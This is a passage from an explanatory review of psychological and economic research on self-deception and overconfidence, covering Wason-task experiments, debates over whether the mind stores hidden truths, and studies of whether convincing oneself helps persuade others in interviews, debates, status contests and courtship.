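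Of the students whose own type the hypothesis linked to early death, 46 per cent (11 of 24) chose the right pair, compared with 10 per cent (2 of 20) of the others. Nearly everyone picked the man of the type in question, but the first group was more likely to also check the man who had died late.

The second experiment, with 80 students, used the harder standard instructions, which let people choose any number of cards. The rules were stereotypes that the students had supplied, such as "All women are bad drivers" or "All Asian Americans are smart". The share of students who solved the problem depended on whether the stereotype was flattering and whether it was about their own group.

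| | About the student's own group | About another group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative stereotype | 52% (of 31) | 16% (of 25) |
| Positive stereotype | 14% (of 14) | 20% (of 10) |

Dawson and colleagues considered whether people did better because they knew the stereotypes about their own group well. If so, familiarity should have helped with positive stereotypes too, and it did not. Another explanation fits the results better. A woman who drives well is herself a counterexample to the rule about women drivers, so she may easily think of checking a good driver even if she has no wish to refute the rule. The first experiment avoids this problem because no student was an example of someone who had died late. It is the better evidence, although it rests on only 13 correct answers.

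Both experiments suggest that many people who fail Wason's puzzle could solve it. The students came from the same university and had the same cards, and those in the first experiment had as much time as they wanted. Wanting to be right does not seem to be enough, since people offered money for correct answers in earlier studies tried harder without doing much better. Having a reason to doubt the particular rule helped more than a general reason to be careful had. Dawson and colleagues doubt that the threatened students would do any better on the next abstract puzzle.

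The students who failed may have withheld deliberation only to save effort. Most of them had no stake in the rule and were reasoning as people ordinarily do. Those testing a flattering claim about their own group had a reason to leave it unexamined, but their success rate of 14 per cent is close to the usual one, and there were only 14 of them. The experiments show that an unwelcome claim can prompt people to reason when they otherwise wouldn't, but not that a welcome claim suppresses reasoning they would otherwise have done.

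The effect may also be harder to find outside such tidy conditions. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015) used a variant of the puzzle with claims about the 2012 American presidential election. People's reasoning depended on the combination of their ideology, which candidate the claim predicted would win, and whether they took the test before or after the vote.

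### Is the truth still stored somewhere?

Someone who deceives another person knows the truth and intends the other to believe something false. Taken literally, deceiving oneself would mean believing and disbelieving the same thing, and carrying out a plan that should fail as soon as one notices it. In *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon* (1979), Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim accepted the contradiction in belief. They required that a self-deceiver hold both beliefs at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. On this two-representation account, the mind stores both the truth and the falsehood but keeps the truth from awareness.

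Gur and Sackeim tested for self-deception by playing people recordings of voices, including their own. Some participants failed to recognise their own voice, yet their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, rose as it did when people recognised themselves. Gur and Sackeim inferred that these participants knew the voice at some level and had a motive for not acknowledging it. The inference is doubtful because a bodily response may reflect familiarity without amounting to a belief. In *Inadequacy of Voice Recognition as a Demonstration of Self-Deception* (1983), Douglas and Gibbins found a similar mismatch when people heard the voices of acquaintances, which they had no obvious motive not to recognise.

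Steven Pinker nevertheless defended the two-representation account in his comment on von Hippel and Trivers, *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011). He argued that an inaccurate belief is not yet self-deception, which also needs an accurate one. On this view, a person who is merely wrong about his abilities has made an error, and calling every convenient error self-deception stretches a good theory too far. The two-representation account also has an evolutionary attraction, since a creature that stores the truth out of sight might still use it to avoid harm. (Pinker's comment makes a separate argument about the rules that turn beliefs into actions, which concerns overconfidence.)

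Von Hippel and Trivers reply that the mind does not need to hide a truth it never took in. They give the example of a person who chooses not to question an acquaintance because the answers might be unwelcome. A man can deceive his wife by keeping a fact from reaching her, and they see no reason why he could not deceive himself in the same way. The worked example supports their account of the mechanism. When the searcher stops after one good signal, no part of her knows whether the next two would have been bad, yet she favours the good state more often than she would after a full search.

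A suspicion is enough for a person to choose which acquaintance to avoid, although a defender of two representations could argue that she must already know something. She might think it 30 per cent likely that he has bad news, and find the thought unpleasant enough to talk to somebody else. She then has an accurate estimate of a risk, but no hidden knowledge of the fact itself.

The philosopher Alfred Mele had already argued in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) that a person deceives herself when her wishes bias how she treats the evidence, she comes to a false belief as a result, and the evidence she has supports the opposite. He does not require the last condition in every case, so his account can include people who avoided the contrary evidence altogether. In his view, ordinary self-deception involves neither an intention to deceive nor a hidden true belief. Mele draws on a psychological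 theory, which also fits Ditto and Lopez's results, that people demand less evidence for a conclusion when wrongly rejecting it would be worse for them than wrongly accepting it.

Lynch agrees that self-deceivers do not intend to deceive themselves, but thinks they bring about their false beliefs by intentionally looking for flaws in unwelcome evidence, as the coffee drinkers may have done. He contrasts them with a person who searches fairly but whose wishes bring favourable memories to mind more easily. She does nothing intentional to cause this bias, so she seems less responsible for it.

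In Lynch's main example, an Irish court jailed a woman in 2008 for plotting to have her wealthy partner and his two sons killed. The evidence included her emails to the would-be hitman, phone records, and traces of the poison ricin found in the hitman's possession. Her partner refused to believe she was guilty. He defended her in court, visited her in prison and paid private investigators to support her appeal. Lynch argues that a man who risks his money and reputation on a belief really holds it, and that there is no reason to suppose he secretly knew better. The argument is persuasive for this man, but people who risk less may still secretly know the truth.

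The psychologist Robert Kurzban objects to the term itself in *Two Problems with "Self-Deception"* (2011). He sees the mind as a collection of specialised modules that do not share all their information. Someone looking at a visual illusion, for example, can know that two lines are equal while still seeing one as longer. If such contradictions are common, a mind can hold both the truth and a falsehood without any special process for hiding one of them. Kurzban also argues that there is no single self to deceive or be deceived. On his account, the modules that deal with other people may simply use a flattering version of events because it is useful for that task.

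Part of this dispute is about the word "self-deception", since a reader who accepts Gur and Sackeim's definition can call most of von Hippel and Trivers's cases motivated bias. But whether the mind stores the truth also affects how much the false belief can harm the person who holds it. A car seller who unconsciously knows that the gearbox is faulty may somehow steer the test drive away from the hills, though he may also give himself away if that knowledge affects his manner. A seller who never had the gearbox checked can't reveal the fault, but he also has no warning of it. The two arrangements would suit different lies, and the evidence that people store the truth unconsciously is much weaker than the evidence that they search for and scrutinise information unevenly.

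### Testing for a motive

All of this assumes that wishes cause the bias, but prior beliefs would often produce the same result. A woman who has drunk coffee for years without ill effects has some reason to doubt an alarming article about caffeine, whatever she would like to be true. Von Hippel and Trivers propose a test using self-affirmation, in which people bolster their self-image, typically by writing about a value that matters to them. If the bias protects her self-image, it should shrink once she feels secure. If it comes from her prior beliefs or a flaw in her reasoning, writing an essay about friendship should make no difference, since the essay contains no information about caffeine.

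Several experiments have found, as predicted, that people are more open to unwelcome evidence after affirming an important value. In *Do Messages about Health Risks Threaten the Self?* (2000), Sherman, Nelson and Steele again gave women an article linking caffeine to breast disease. Coffee drinkers who had first affirmed an important value accepted its conclusion more readily than those who had not. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Cohen, Aronson and Steele found that people with firm views on the death penalty judged a report against their side less harshly after a similar exercise.

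These results are hard to explain by prior beliefs alone, but they do not show exactly what changed. Writing about a cherished value may also improve people's mood or make the issue seem less important, and either effect could make them more open to bad news. A bias that survives the exercise may still be motivated, because people want many things besides thinking well of themselves.

Testing for self-deception by checking whether a boost to self-image reduces bias poses a particular difficulty for a theory about deceiving others. Writing a page about his love of music may bolster a car seller's self-image, but he will want the buyer's money just as much afterward. If his wish for a sale directly biases his view of the gearbox, the boost should leave that bias intact. The test can detect the bias only if selection made people persuasive through their self-regard, so that the seller believes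 in his car because he likes to think of himself as honest.

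## Experiments on convincing oneself before convincing others

To test whether a wish to persuade biases belief, experimenters can offer some participants a reward for winning over an audience, tell others nothing about the reward, and compare what the two groups privately believe. This is a more direct test than boosting people's self-image.

Von Hippel and Trivers's theory makes three predictions for these experiments. People who expect to persuade others should shift their own beliefs towards what they will have to argue. This shift should come from how they handle information, for instance by ending a search early. Convincing themselves should then make them more persuasive. The first and third predictions matter most, because they test whether there is any self-deception to explain and whether people gain from it. A failure to find biased searching would count less against the theory,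 since people can reach a welcome belief in other ways.

Trivers published his idea in 1976, but Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that few psychologists knew of it and that he did not test it until he met von Hippel. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2017 or later.

### What people believe before they make their case

The cleanest evidence that beliefs shift comes from a Munich laboratory. In the first of two experiments in *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019), 288 people had ten minutes to solve 15 pattern puzzles from an intelligence test. They were placed in anonymous groups of four, and the two best scorers in each group earned €2. Nobody learned the results until the end. After the test, half the participants, the contestants, read that they would soon meet four "employers" face to face and could earn €15 if an employer judged them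 to be in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about interviews. All participants then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two.

Because two people in every group of four finish in the top two, accurate estimates of one's chance of doing so would average 50 per cent. The half who did not know about the interview gave an average of 57.8 per cent, and the contestants, who did know, gave 62.0 per cent. People therefore overrated themselves even with nobody to persuade, and the prospect of an interview added 4.2 percentage points, about a third of the contestants' 12-point overestimate.

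This result is fragile on its own. If the interview had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about one time in twenty (p = 0.049), and it is no longer statistically significant without one uninformed participant who put their chances at 5 per cent. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore repeated the comparison with 400 new people and found stronger evidence. Contestants averaged 60.8 per cent and the others 54.4 per cent, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred.

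Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same effect among people who debate public questions as a serious hobby, rather than in interviews about puzzle scores. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. Debaters at these events are randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion, then have 15 minutes to prepare and may not look anything up. Just before speaking, they answered questions with money at stake.

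Some questions concerned facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, debaters judged whether more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area, Europe's zone of open borders. Debaters also estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the debates in other rooms. Their own debate did not count, so their estimates could not simply reflect confidence in their own skill.

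Debaters assigned to argue for a motion thought factual statements that favored it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chances of winning the debates in other rooms 5.9 points higher than their opponents did. The two groups had held the same factual beliefs before they were assigned sides. A third measure, in which debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, showed no clear effect before the debate.

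Hearing the other side for an hour did little to change the gaps, which were afterwards 5.1 points on the facts and 7.9 points on the other debates. Neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, since at the online events they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it. On the second day of those events, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 per cent as large as it had been straight after the debate. More experienced debaters showed roughly half as much bias about facts, but no less bias about which side would win.

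Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed these data in several other ways, and the main results held. Accounting for debaters' earlier answers, for example, reduced the factual gap only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. The reanalysis checked the calculations but involved no new debates. It also found that nearly all the movement between early and later answers occurred among those arguing for a motion, whereas Schwardmann and colleagues had compared debaters with neutral adjudicators and concluded that both sides moved equally. This movement is a rough measure because the early and later questions differed, and it remains unclear whether people resist persuading themselves of a "no".

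The weakest effect comes from an experiment that von Hippel helped to design. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave about 600 Americans an online general-knowledge quiz of 30 questions. Half then wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and estimated their own score afterwards. The other half made the estimate first. Both tasks paid $1 to people in the top half and $2 to those in the top tenth. Both groups averaged about 24 correct answers. Those who wrote the essay first guessed 23.2 on average, and the others guessed 22.5.

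The essay writers were therefore more confident but also closer to the truth, because both groups had underrated themselves. Both groups overrated themselves relative to other people, however, with the essay writers claiming to have beaten 73 per cent of participants and the others 70 per cent. A version with 100 Australian students fits the theory better, because the essay writers overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions and the others underestimated theirs by 1.6. The theory predicts only that wanting to persuade others raises people's beliefs about themselves. Whether this makes a person less accurate depends on what she believed at the start, and someone who underrated herself may lose no accuracy.

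To compare these results with earlier ones, Schwardmann and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. They included the experiment in which Babcock and colleagues had negotiators predict a judge's ruling, and a later replication by Hippel and Hoeppner.

| Study | Belief | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | What a judge would award | 0.93 |
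| The same, in Hippel and Hoeppner's replication | What a judge would award | 0.39 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, both experiments | Own rank on a puzzle test | 0.31 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Facts that favour one side of a motion | 0.26 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Which side wins the other debates | 0.23 |
| Soldà and colleagues, online | Own quiz score | 0.11 |

The debaters' figures measure the gap between two groups that the organisers pushed in opposite directions, so each group moved by only about half that much on average. Across seven laboratory studies the average effect was 0.87, nearly five times the debaters' average when the charity measure is included. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects are larger because journals prefer striking results and experimenters choose topics on which people can easily fool themselves. The newer, larger studies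 are probably the better guide. They suggest that wanting to persuade shifts beliefs fairly reliably, but only by a few percentage points, which is too little to turn a pessimist into an optimist.

### Whether they mean what they report

A contestant who reports a 62 per cent chance of being in the top two may believe it, or may be exaggerating in preparation for persuading others. Trivers's argument concerns the first case, because someone who knowingly exaggerates still has to hide the truth.

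Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, concluded from four experiments and a survey of professional advisers that advisers display overconfidence to promote themselves, even when others punish them for it. These displays are weak evidence of what advisers privately believe.

For this reason the recent studies paid people for accuracy. In Munich, participants named their percentage chance of being in the top two, and the computer drew a percentage at random. If the draw was higher than the number they had named, they entered a lottery for €3 with the drawn chance of winning. If it was lower, they won the €3 only if they were in the top two. Under this rule it is best to be honest. Suppose a woman believes her chance is 50 per cent but names 62. If the computer draws 55, she gives up a 55 per cent chance of winning the money for one she believes is only 50 per cent.

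However, if every draw is equally likely, the penalty for exaggerating by 12 points averages only about 2 cents, which would hardly deter anyone with a reason to exaggerate. The contestants' lack of an obvious reason is more telling. They reported confidentially, before meeting anyone, and no employer ever saw their reports. In their second experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for two possible motives, wanting to appear consistent to the experimenters and wanting to feel less guilty about a planned lie, and found no evidence of either.

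The online debating competitions offer a stronger test, with a prize of either €5 or €50 for an accurate answer. The larger prize did not reduce the bias about facts. The bias about which side would win was a gap of 9 points with the smaller prize and 5 with the larger, but that difference could easily be chance. The bias also cost debaters money. Adjudicators, who answered the same questions without a side to defend, had a 69 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with about 65 per cent for debaters. When the prize was €50, this difference was worth €2 a question. Adjudicators may know more, though, so the bias itself may have cost debaters less.

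People also act on such beliefs. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche that Schwardmann and colleagues describe, some financial advisers earned a commission for recommending a particular asset. When they later chose for themselves, they were 17 percentage points more likely to take that asset than advisers without a commission, which suggests that they had come to believe their own advice.

This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the shift as empty talk. It does not settle Pinker's dispute with von Hippel and Trivers about hidden knowledge, because paying people for accuracy can draw out only estimates they can consciously access. A contestant might unconsciously hold a more realistic view of his score and still report 62 per cent.

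### How they come to believe it

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, ran an experiment on how people gather information before trying to persuade others. They asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus based on its effectiveness. One group had to make him seem likable, another had to make him seem unlikable, and a third could convey whatever impression they formed. To learn about Mark, participants watched a series of short videos and could stop after any of them. Some saw him recycle and return a lost wallet in the early videos, then catcall a woman and punch a friend in the last ones, while others saw the bad behavior first.

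Smith and colleagues paid people to either praise or criticise a man named Mark, and let them decide when to stop watching videos of his behaviour. People stopped sooner when the first videos supported the case they were paid to make, whether flattering or damaging. Their private opinions also tended to match what they had watched. Those who had watched mostly good behaviour in order to praise Mark came to like him more.

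The woman in the worked example stopped as soon as good signals led, but stopping early could not raise her average confidence as long as she read each signal correctly. That limit need not apply to Mark's viewers, because the experimenters had fixed the order of the videos. A viewer who has just seen Mark return a wallet does not know that he will behave worse in later scenes. If she stops there, she will think too well of him even though she has judged every scene fairly. The same thing can happen in real life, for instance when a seller shows the best rooms of a house first.

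Viewers may also have stopped watching to save effort. A person who has to write something nice about Mark needs a few nice things to mention. Once she has them, another video takes more time without helping her write. Her good opinion of him would then be a by-product of stopping early, and she would have had no need to protect it from bad news.

Soldà and colleagues also tested the search for information by letting participants in one version of their experiment choose ten quiz questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Online, those about to write the persuasive essay had got 80 per cent of their chosen questions right, compared with 67 per cent for those about to estimate their score. The essay writers' overall success rate was also about 80 per cent, so they had drawn a representative sample rather than sought good news. The other group had chosen a disproportionate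 share of questions they had got wrong.

Someone who wants an accurate estimate should check the answers she is unsure of, since confirming what she already knows teaches her little. The online essay writers therefore passed up useful information more than they collected flattering information. The students in the laboratory version did both. Those about to write the essay checked questions on which they had done 12 points better than on the whole quiz, while those about to estimate their score checked questions on which they had done 5 points worse.

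It is less clear whether these choices produced the inflated beliefs. If they did, the wish to persuade should have inflated beliefs more among people who could choose their feedback than among people who could not. Online, the gap in overestimation between essay writers and other participants was 1.2 questions when participants chose their feedback, 0.7 when the experimenters chose it, and 0.6 when participants received none. The gaps are in the predicted order, but the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance, and Soldà and colleagues report that this prediction failed.

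Soldà and colleagues also used a statistical method to estimate how much people's beliefs rose when they got better feedback, and found a clear effect when they combined the online and laboratory data. The method assumes that the order of the tasks affects beliefs only by changing which questions people check. They call this assumption restrictive, and the Munich results suggest that it is wrong. Contestants there had no feedback to choose when they first stated their beliefs, yet the prospect of an interview raised those beliefs. People can evidently convince themselves without biased searching, though it may add to the effect.

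Debaters could not consult any source during their 15 minutes of preparation, so they had to think of arguments themselves. Just before speaking, 57 per cent of the arguments they could name supported their own side. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the bias to uneven effort: a debater looks harder for arguments on his own side, finds more of them, and then judges the motion as if he had searched both sides equally.

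This explanation is a difficulty for the evolutionary account because it treats convincing oneself as a side effect of preparing an argument, which needs no benefit of its own to explain it. A debater has to prepare his assigned case, and if he then judges the motion by whatever comes to mind, he will lean towards his own side even if believing in it does not help him win. The same could be true of the essay writers, who estimated their scores after spending some minutes explaining how well they had done.

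The Munich experiment is harder to explain in this way. The contestants only had to name a number in the interview, and they stated their beliefs before preparing anything, though some may have begun rehearsing mentally. In a 2017 version of their paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele add that the prospect of an interview had a larger effect on people who thought confidence would help them persuade, as one would expect if the benefit of confidence drives the belief. But these opinions about confidence were not randomly assigned, and in the published paper Schwardmann and van der Weele call this evidence only suggestive.

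### Whether belief makes them persuasive

Confident people may be persuasive for reasons other than their confidence. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that students gave higher estimates of ability to classmates who were overconfident about their grades. But verbal skill might raise both a student's opinion of himself and his classmates' opinion of him, and a student whose classmates admire him has some reason to think highly of himself. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change a person's confidence while holding everything else constant.

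Schwardmann and van der Weele varied their contestants' confidence by giving them unreliable news. Before the interviews, a computer drew a ball for each contestant from one of two urns. If the contestant was in the top two, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones. If not, the numbers were reversed. A black ball was therefore good news that was wrong a quarter of the time. Contestants knew how the draw worked, and those who drew black became more confident. Among contestants with the same true result, chance alone decided who drew black, so those who did and those who didn't should have been equally charming and intelligent on average.

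The uninformed participants then acted as employers. Each sat opposite four contestants in turn, as in speed dating. The contestant spoke one sentence, giving the percentage chance that he or she had been in the top two, and the employer had a few seconds to study the speaker's face and posture. Employers then estimated each contestant's chances, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning €10.

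Employers rated contestants who had drawn a black ball 5.7 points higher than others with the same true result. Schwardmann and van der Weele calculate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points. This figure comes from the 96 contestants in the ordinary sessions, and plausible values range widely, from 0.07 to 0.57. It is still the best evidence in this group of studies that believing something oneself helps to persuade others.

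The calculation is valid only if the ball affected employers solely through the contestant's confidence, but good news can also cheer people up. A contestant who has just drawn a black ball may smile more, and employers may like a smile whatever its cause. The experiment cannot separate confidence from good mood. This matters for a theory about hiding lies, because if good mood sways employers, a cheerful liar could do as well as someone who believes what they are saying.

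The confidence in this test also came from a ball, not from self-deception, so estimating the benefit of self-deception requires combining the two halves of the research. The prospect of an interview raised beliefs by 4 to 6 points. If each of those points raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, the total increase would be only 1 or 2 points.

Even this gain comes at the expense of other contestants. Each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200 per cent, since two of the four contestants had to be in the top two. If all four had become equally more confident, employers could not have rated them all more highly. Self-deception could then be worthwhile for each contestant while leaving the group no better off.

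The other studies support this prediction less firmly. Other participants found the essays about Mark more convincing when the writers had come to believe the view they were paid to defend. But writers who never saw Mark punch a friend also had nothing awkward to leave out, and that alone may have made their essays more convincing, regardless of what they believed.

In Soldà and colleagues' online experiment, reviewers guessed that people who wrote the essay first had answered 22.4 questions correctly, compared with 21.8 for those who wrote it second. They did not find the first group's essays more convincing. Soldà and colleagues estimate that each extra question a writer believed she had got right raised the reviewers' guess by 0.6. This estimate is statistically significant in the laboratory and in the combined data, but not online. It is valid only if the order of the tasks affected the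 essays solely through the writer's confidence. That is doubtful, because those who wrote the essay first reported their beliefs only after finishing it, and writing a good essay may have made them more confident.

Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side. These scores are a demanding test of persuasion, since the judges are experienced and debaters care a good deal about their scores. But someone who already thinks large technology companies need regulating has probably read more about the subject and will argue the case better for that reason. Brunetti and colleagues could not check the link between beliefs and scores themselves, because publishing individual scores would have identified the debaters.

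### Persuasion, deception and reproduction

None of these experiments measured the signs that give liars away, although the theory originally proposed that self-deception evolved to hide them. The debaters deceived no one about their convictions, since every adjudicator knew that the sides were assigned at random. People who wrote about Mark could praise him sincerely for the good things they had seen. A conviction that makes a speaker more fluent or energetic will help him whether his claim is true or false, and would do so even if no one could detect lies.

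The Munich interviews come closest to testing for deception cues, because contestants could claim any number. Schwardmann and van der Weele found that among contestants who stated the same percentage, employers' estimates rose by 0.29 points for each extra point of private confidence. By that figure, if two contestants both claimed an 80 per cent chance, but one believed it and the other privately thought 60, employers would rate the sincere one about 6 points higher.

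That is close to the 4- and 8-point advantages that truthful speakers had over liars in the lie-detection research, although the scales differ, since the employers here estimated a probability and did not accuse anybody of lying. The figure is also uncertain, and anything from under 1 point to 11 would fit the data. But it suggests that the employers responded to something besides the exaggerators' words, which could have been signs of deceit or merely a less cheerful manner.

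Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether private confidence helps contestants persuade employers by removing signs of lying. In a third of their sessions, employers first had three minutes of training in supposed signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. If confidence helps by removing these signs, it should have helped more with trained employers. The trained employers' estimates followed contestants' true results and showed no benefit from confidence. However, very few contestants in these sessions had drawn a misleading ball, so confidence and ability were closely correlated, and Schwardmann and van der Weele treat the result as uninterpretable.

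In a proper test, people who believe a false claim and people who know it is false would both defend it under questioning by friends or relatives. The test would also need to separate the effect of belief from the effect of good mood, perhaps by cheering up some of the liars with unrelated good news.

The inference from winning an interview to leaving more descendants is even weaker. The Munich contestants met strangers for a few seconds and never saw them again. They could win €15 and had almost nothing to lose by being wrong. If each point in an employer's estimate also added a point to a contestant's chance of being paid, the extra confidence that the interview produced was worth 20 to 30 cents. That confidence also made the contestant's private report less accurate, but this cost only 1 to 2 cents, so self-deception was almost certain to be profitable.

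Outside the laboratory, an overconfident applicant may get a job he cannot do, and his employer will see his work. According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier believes that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. None of the experiments followed people long enough to test this, and the participants were mostly students, debaters and online workers. The experiments show that a reward for persuading others can change people's beliefs within minutes. This response could come from an inherited tendency or from a habit learned over years of interviews and arguments in which confident people did well.

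## Overconfidence in contests and in motivation

A person who overrates herself could gain in two ways. Other people may respond to her confidence by deferring to her, choosing her as a partner or giving way in a dispute. Her confidence may also lead her to attempt things she would otherwise avoid, even if nobody is watching. Only the first fits Trivers's idea of deceiving oneself to deceive others. Pinker argues that a need for motivation gives a mind no good reason to hold a false belief.

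### Claiming a disputed prize

In 2011, Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in *Nature* of how overconfidence could spread. Two individuals want the same resource, and each claims it if it thinks it is stronger than the other. If only one claims the resource, it takes it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes it. If neither claims it, neither gets anything. Each individual judges the other's strength imperfectly, and an overconfident one also overestimates its own.

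Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 10, and each loses 4 if they fight. One has a strength of 5 and the other 6. Each is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the other's strength by 2. The weaker animal sees its rival's strength as 8 or 4 and claims the prize only when it sees 4. The stronger sees 7 or 3 and claims only when it sees 3. Each therefore claims half the time.

A quarter of the time, the weaker animal claims unopposed and gets 10. Another quarter of the time it fights and loses 4, so it averages 1.5. The stronger animal gets 10 when unopposed and 6 after a fight, and averages 4. If one animal overrates itself by 4 while its rival remains unbiased, the overconfident animal will claim every time, whichever role it is in.

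| | Unbiased | Overrates itself by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it is the weaker | 1.5 | 3 |
| Payoff if it is the stronger | 4 | 8 |
| Average, if both roles are equally likely | 2.75 | 5.5 |

Overconfidence helps a weaker animal get prizes it could not have won in a fight, because stronger rivals sometimes back down by mistake. It also keeps a stronger animal from walking away from fights it would have won.

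Whether overconfidence is beneficial depends on the size of the prize, r, relative to the cost of a fight, c. Against an unbiased rival, an animal that always claims the prize gets r without a fight half the time. The other half, it fights with an even chance of winning and averages r/2 − c. Its overall average is 3r/4 − c/2, which is positive only if the prize is more than two-thirds of the cost of a fight. With a prize of 10, the average falls to zero when the cost of a fight reaches 15.

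As overconfidence spreads, rivals back down less often. If every animal always claims, every meeting is a fight and the average payoff is r/2 − c. Always claiming is then worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than twice the cost. With a prize of 10 and a cost of 4, the whole population can stay overconfident, but each animal averages 1 instead of the 2.75 it would get if all were unbiased. These thresholds apply only to the example. Johnson and Fowler find more generally that populations tend to become overconfident if the prize is large enough compared with the cost of conflict, and that unbiased populations are stable only under limited conditions. They suggest that this may be why overconfidence persists even though it contributes to market bubbles and wars.

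The rival in the model never sees how confident its opponent is, so the model doesn't support the view that confidence wins contests, though people often cite it for that. The rival backs down only because it has misjudged the opponent's strength. Overconfidence helps an animal in this model by leading it to claim, and an animal with accurate beliefs would do just as well if it claimed whenever claiming benefited it on average. Byrne and Kurland's contest between hunger and fear does let rivals respond to displays, but it has to assume that the displays influence them. Experiments are needed to find out whether people respond to overconfidence.

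### Status, romance and popularity

*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), by Cameron Anderson and colleagues, reports six studies of whether overconfidence raises a person's standing in a group. In one, business students ticked the historical names and events they knew on a list that included invented ones. Those who claimed to know the most invented items tended to have the highest status in their project groups at the end of term. Overconfidence also raised status in experiments that artificially increased some people's confidence. Overconfident people talked more and sounded surer of themselves, and others took this as a sign of competence. The last two studies found that wanting status makes people more overconfident, much as the prospect of an interview did in Munich.

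In most of these groups, members had little chance to discover how able anyone was. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore studied what happens when they do, and reported in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013) that group members did not react negatively to people whose overconfidence was revealed. Tenney and colleagues had found in 2007 that the social benefits of overconfidence shrink when someone deliberately exposes it. Both results can be right, because a group that already likes a member may forgive a poor score more readily than a stranger would. But neither result shows how people treat someone whose overconfidence has harmed them, such as a guide who gets them lost.

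Overconfidence is more obviously connected with reproduction in courtship. Sean Murphy, von Hippel and colleagues ran four studies and a computer simulation for *The Role of Overconfidence in Romantic Desirability and Competition* (2015). More than 3,000 people took part in the online experiments, according to the University of Queensland (2015). The researchers measured participants' confidence and had them write dating profiles, which members of the opposite sex then rated. Overconfident people came across as more confident, which made them more attractive. They also came across as more arrogant, which made them less attractive and tended to cancel out the benefit.

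The researchers found that overconfidence helped against rivals. Participants imagined that approaching someone attractive meant also sitting down with a competitor. They were more likely to stay away if the competitor was overconfident, and overconfident participants were more willing to sit down (HuffPost, 2015). In an article for the psychology society SPSP, the researchers write that when the simulation combined these effects, arrogance stopped reducing overall romantic success as competition increased, while the benefit of confidence grew. They add that someone who could appear confident without appearing arrogant would get most of the competitive advantage and also be more attractive.

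These studies are better evidence that appearing confident deters rivals than that sincere belief does. The rivals knew each other only through written profiles, so they could not have noticed a tense face or a strained voice. A person who knowingly exaggerated in a profile might have deterred just as many rivals. The choices were also hypothetical, and a man who says in an online questionnaire that he would avoid an awkward table may behave differently in a real bar.

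Murphy, Fiona Barlow and von Hippel then followed 894 boys at a private school in Australia over two school years. Scientific American reports that they wanted to test together whether overconfidence improves mental health, strengthens motivation and increases popularity. Each boy estimated his percentile among his classmates for intelligence and sporting ability. The estimates averaged 72 for intelligence and 70 for sport, whereas accurate ones would have averaged about 50. The researchers measured ability with grades, a reasoning test and physical tests such as sprints and jumps, and treated a boy as overconfident if he rated himself more highly than his measured ability would predict. They measured popularity by asking each boy to name up to ten of his closest friends at the school.

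Boys who were overconfident about sport gained friends over the following year, but boys who were overconfident about their intelligence did not. At the start of the study, fewer classmates named the intellectually overconfident boys as friends than their ability alone would have predicted. Murphy suggests that sport may have mattered more than schoolwork at an all-boys school. He also notes that the effects on popularity were not large, so the study might have missed a similar effect of intellectual overconfidence.

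The positive result is fairly weak too. Sporting overconfidence predicted a rise in three of the seven measures of a boy's place in the friendship network. Those three overlap, because a boy whom more classmates name as a friend will usually have more connections in total and belong to more groups of mutual friends. A boy may also know things about his sporting ability that a sprint time doesn't measure, such as that he has just made the football team. Murphy and his colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that overconfident boys did not get better at sport in the following year, as they might have done if they had known something the tests missed.

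Together, the studies make it likely that confidence impresses people and that they often fail to discount it when it is unjustified. They provide much less evidence on whether a person must believe in herself to get this benefit. The Munich interviews are still more informative on that question, because they compared contestants who stated the same number but differed in private confidence.

### Confidence as a remedy for weak will

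Confidence might also help someone who has nobody to impress. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, a 2002 paper by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, models this with a person who gives extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. When she plans a difficult task, the effort and the reward are both in the future, so she weighs them fairly. But when it is time to start, the effort is immediate and the reward is still distant, so she is tempted to give up.

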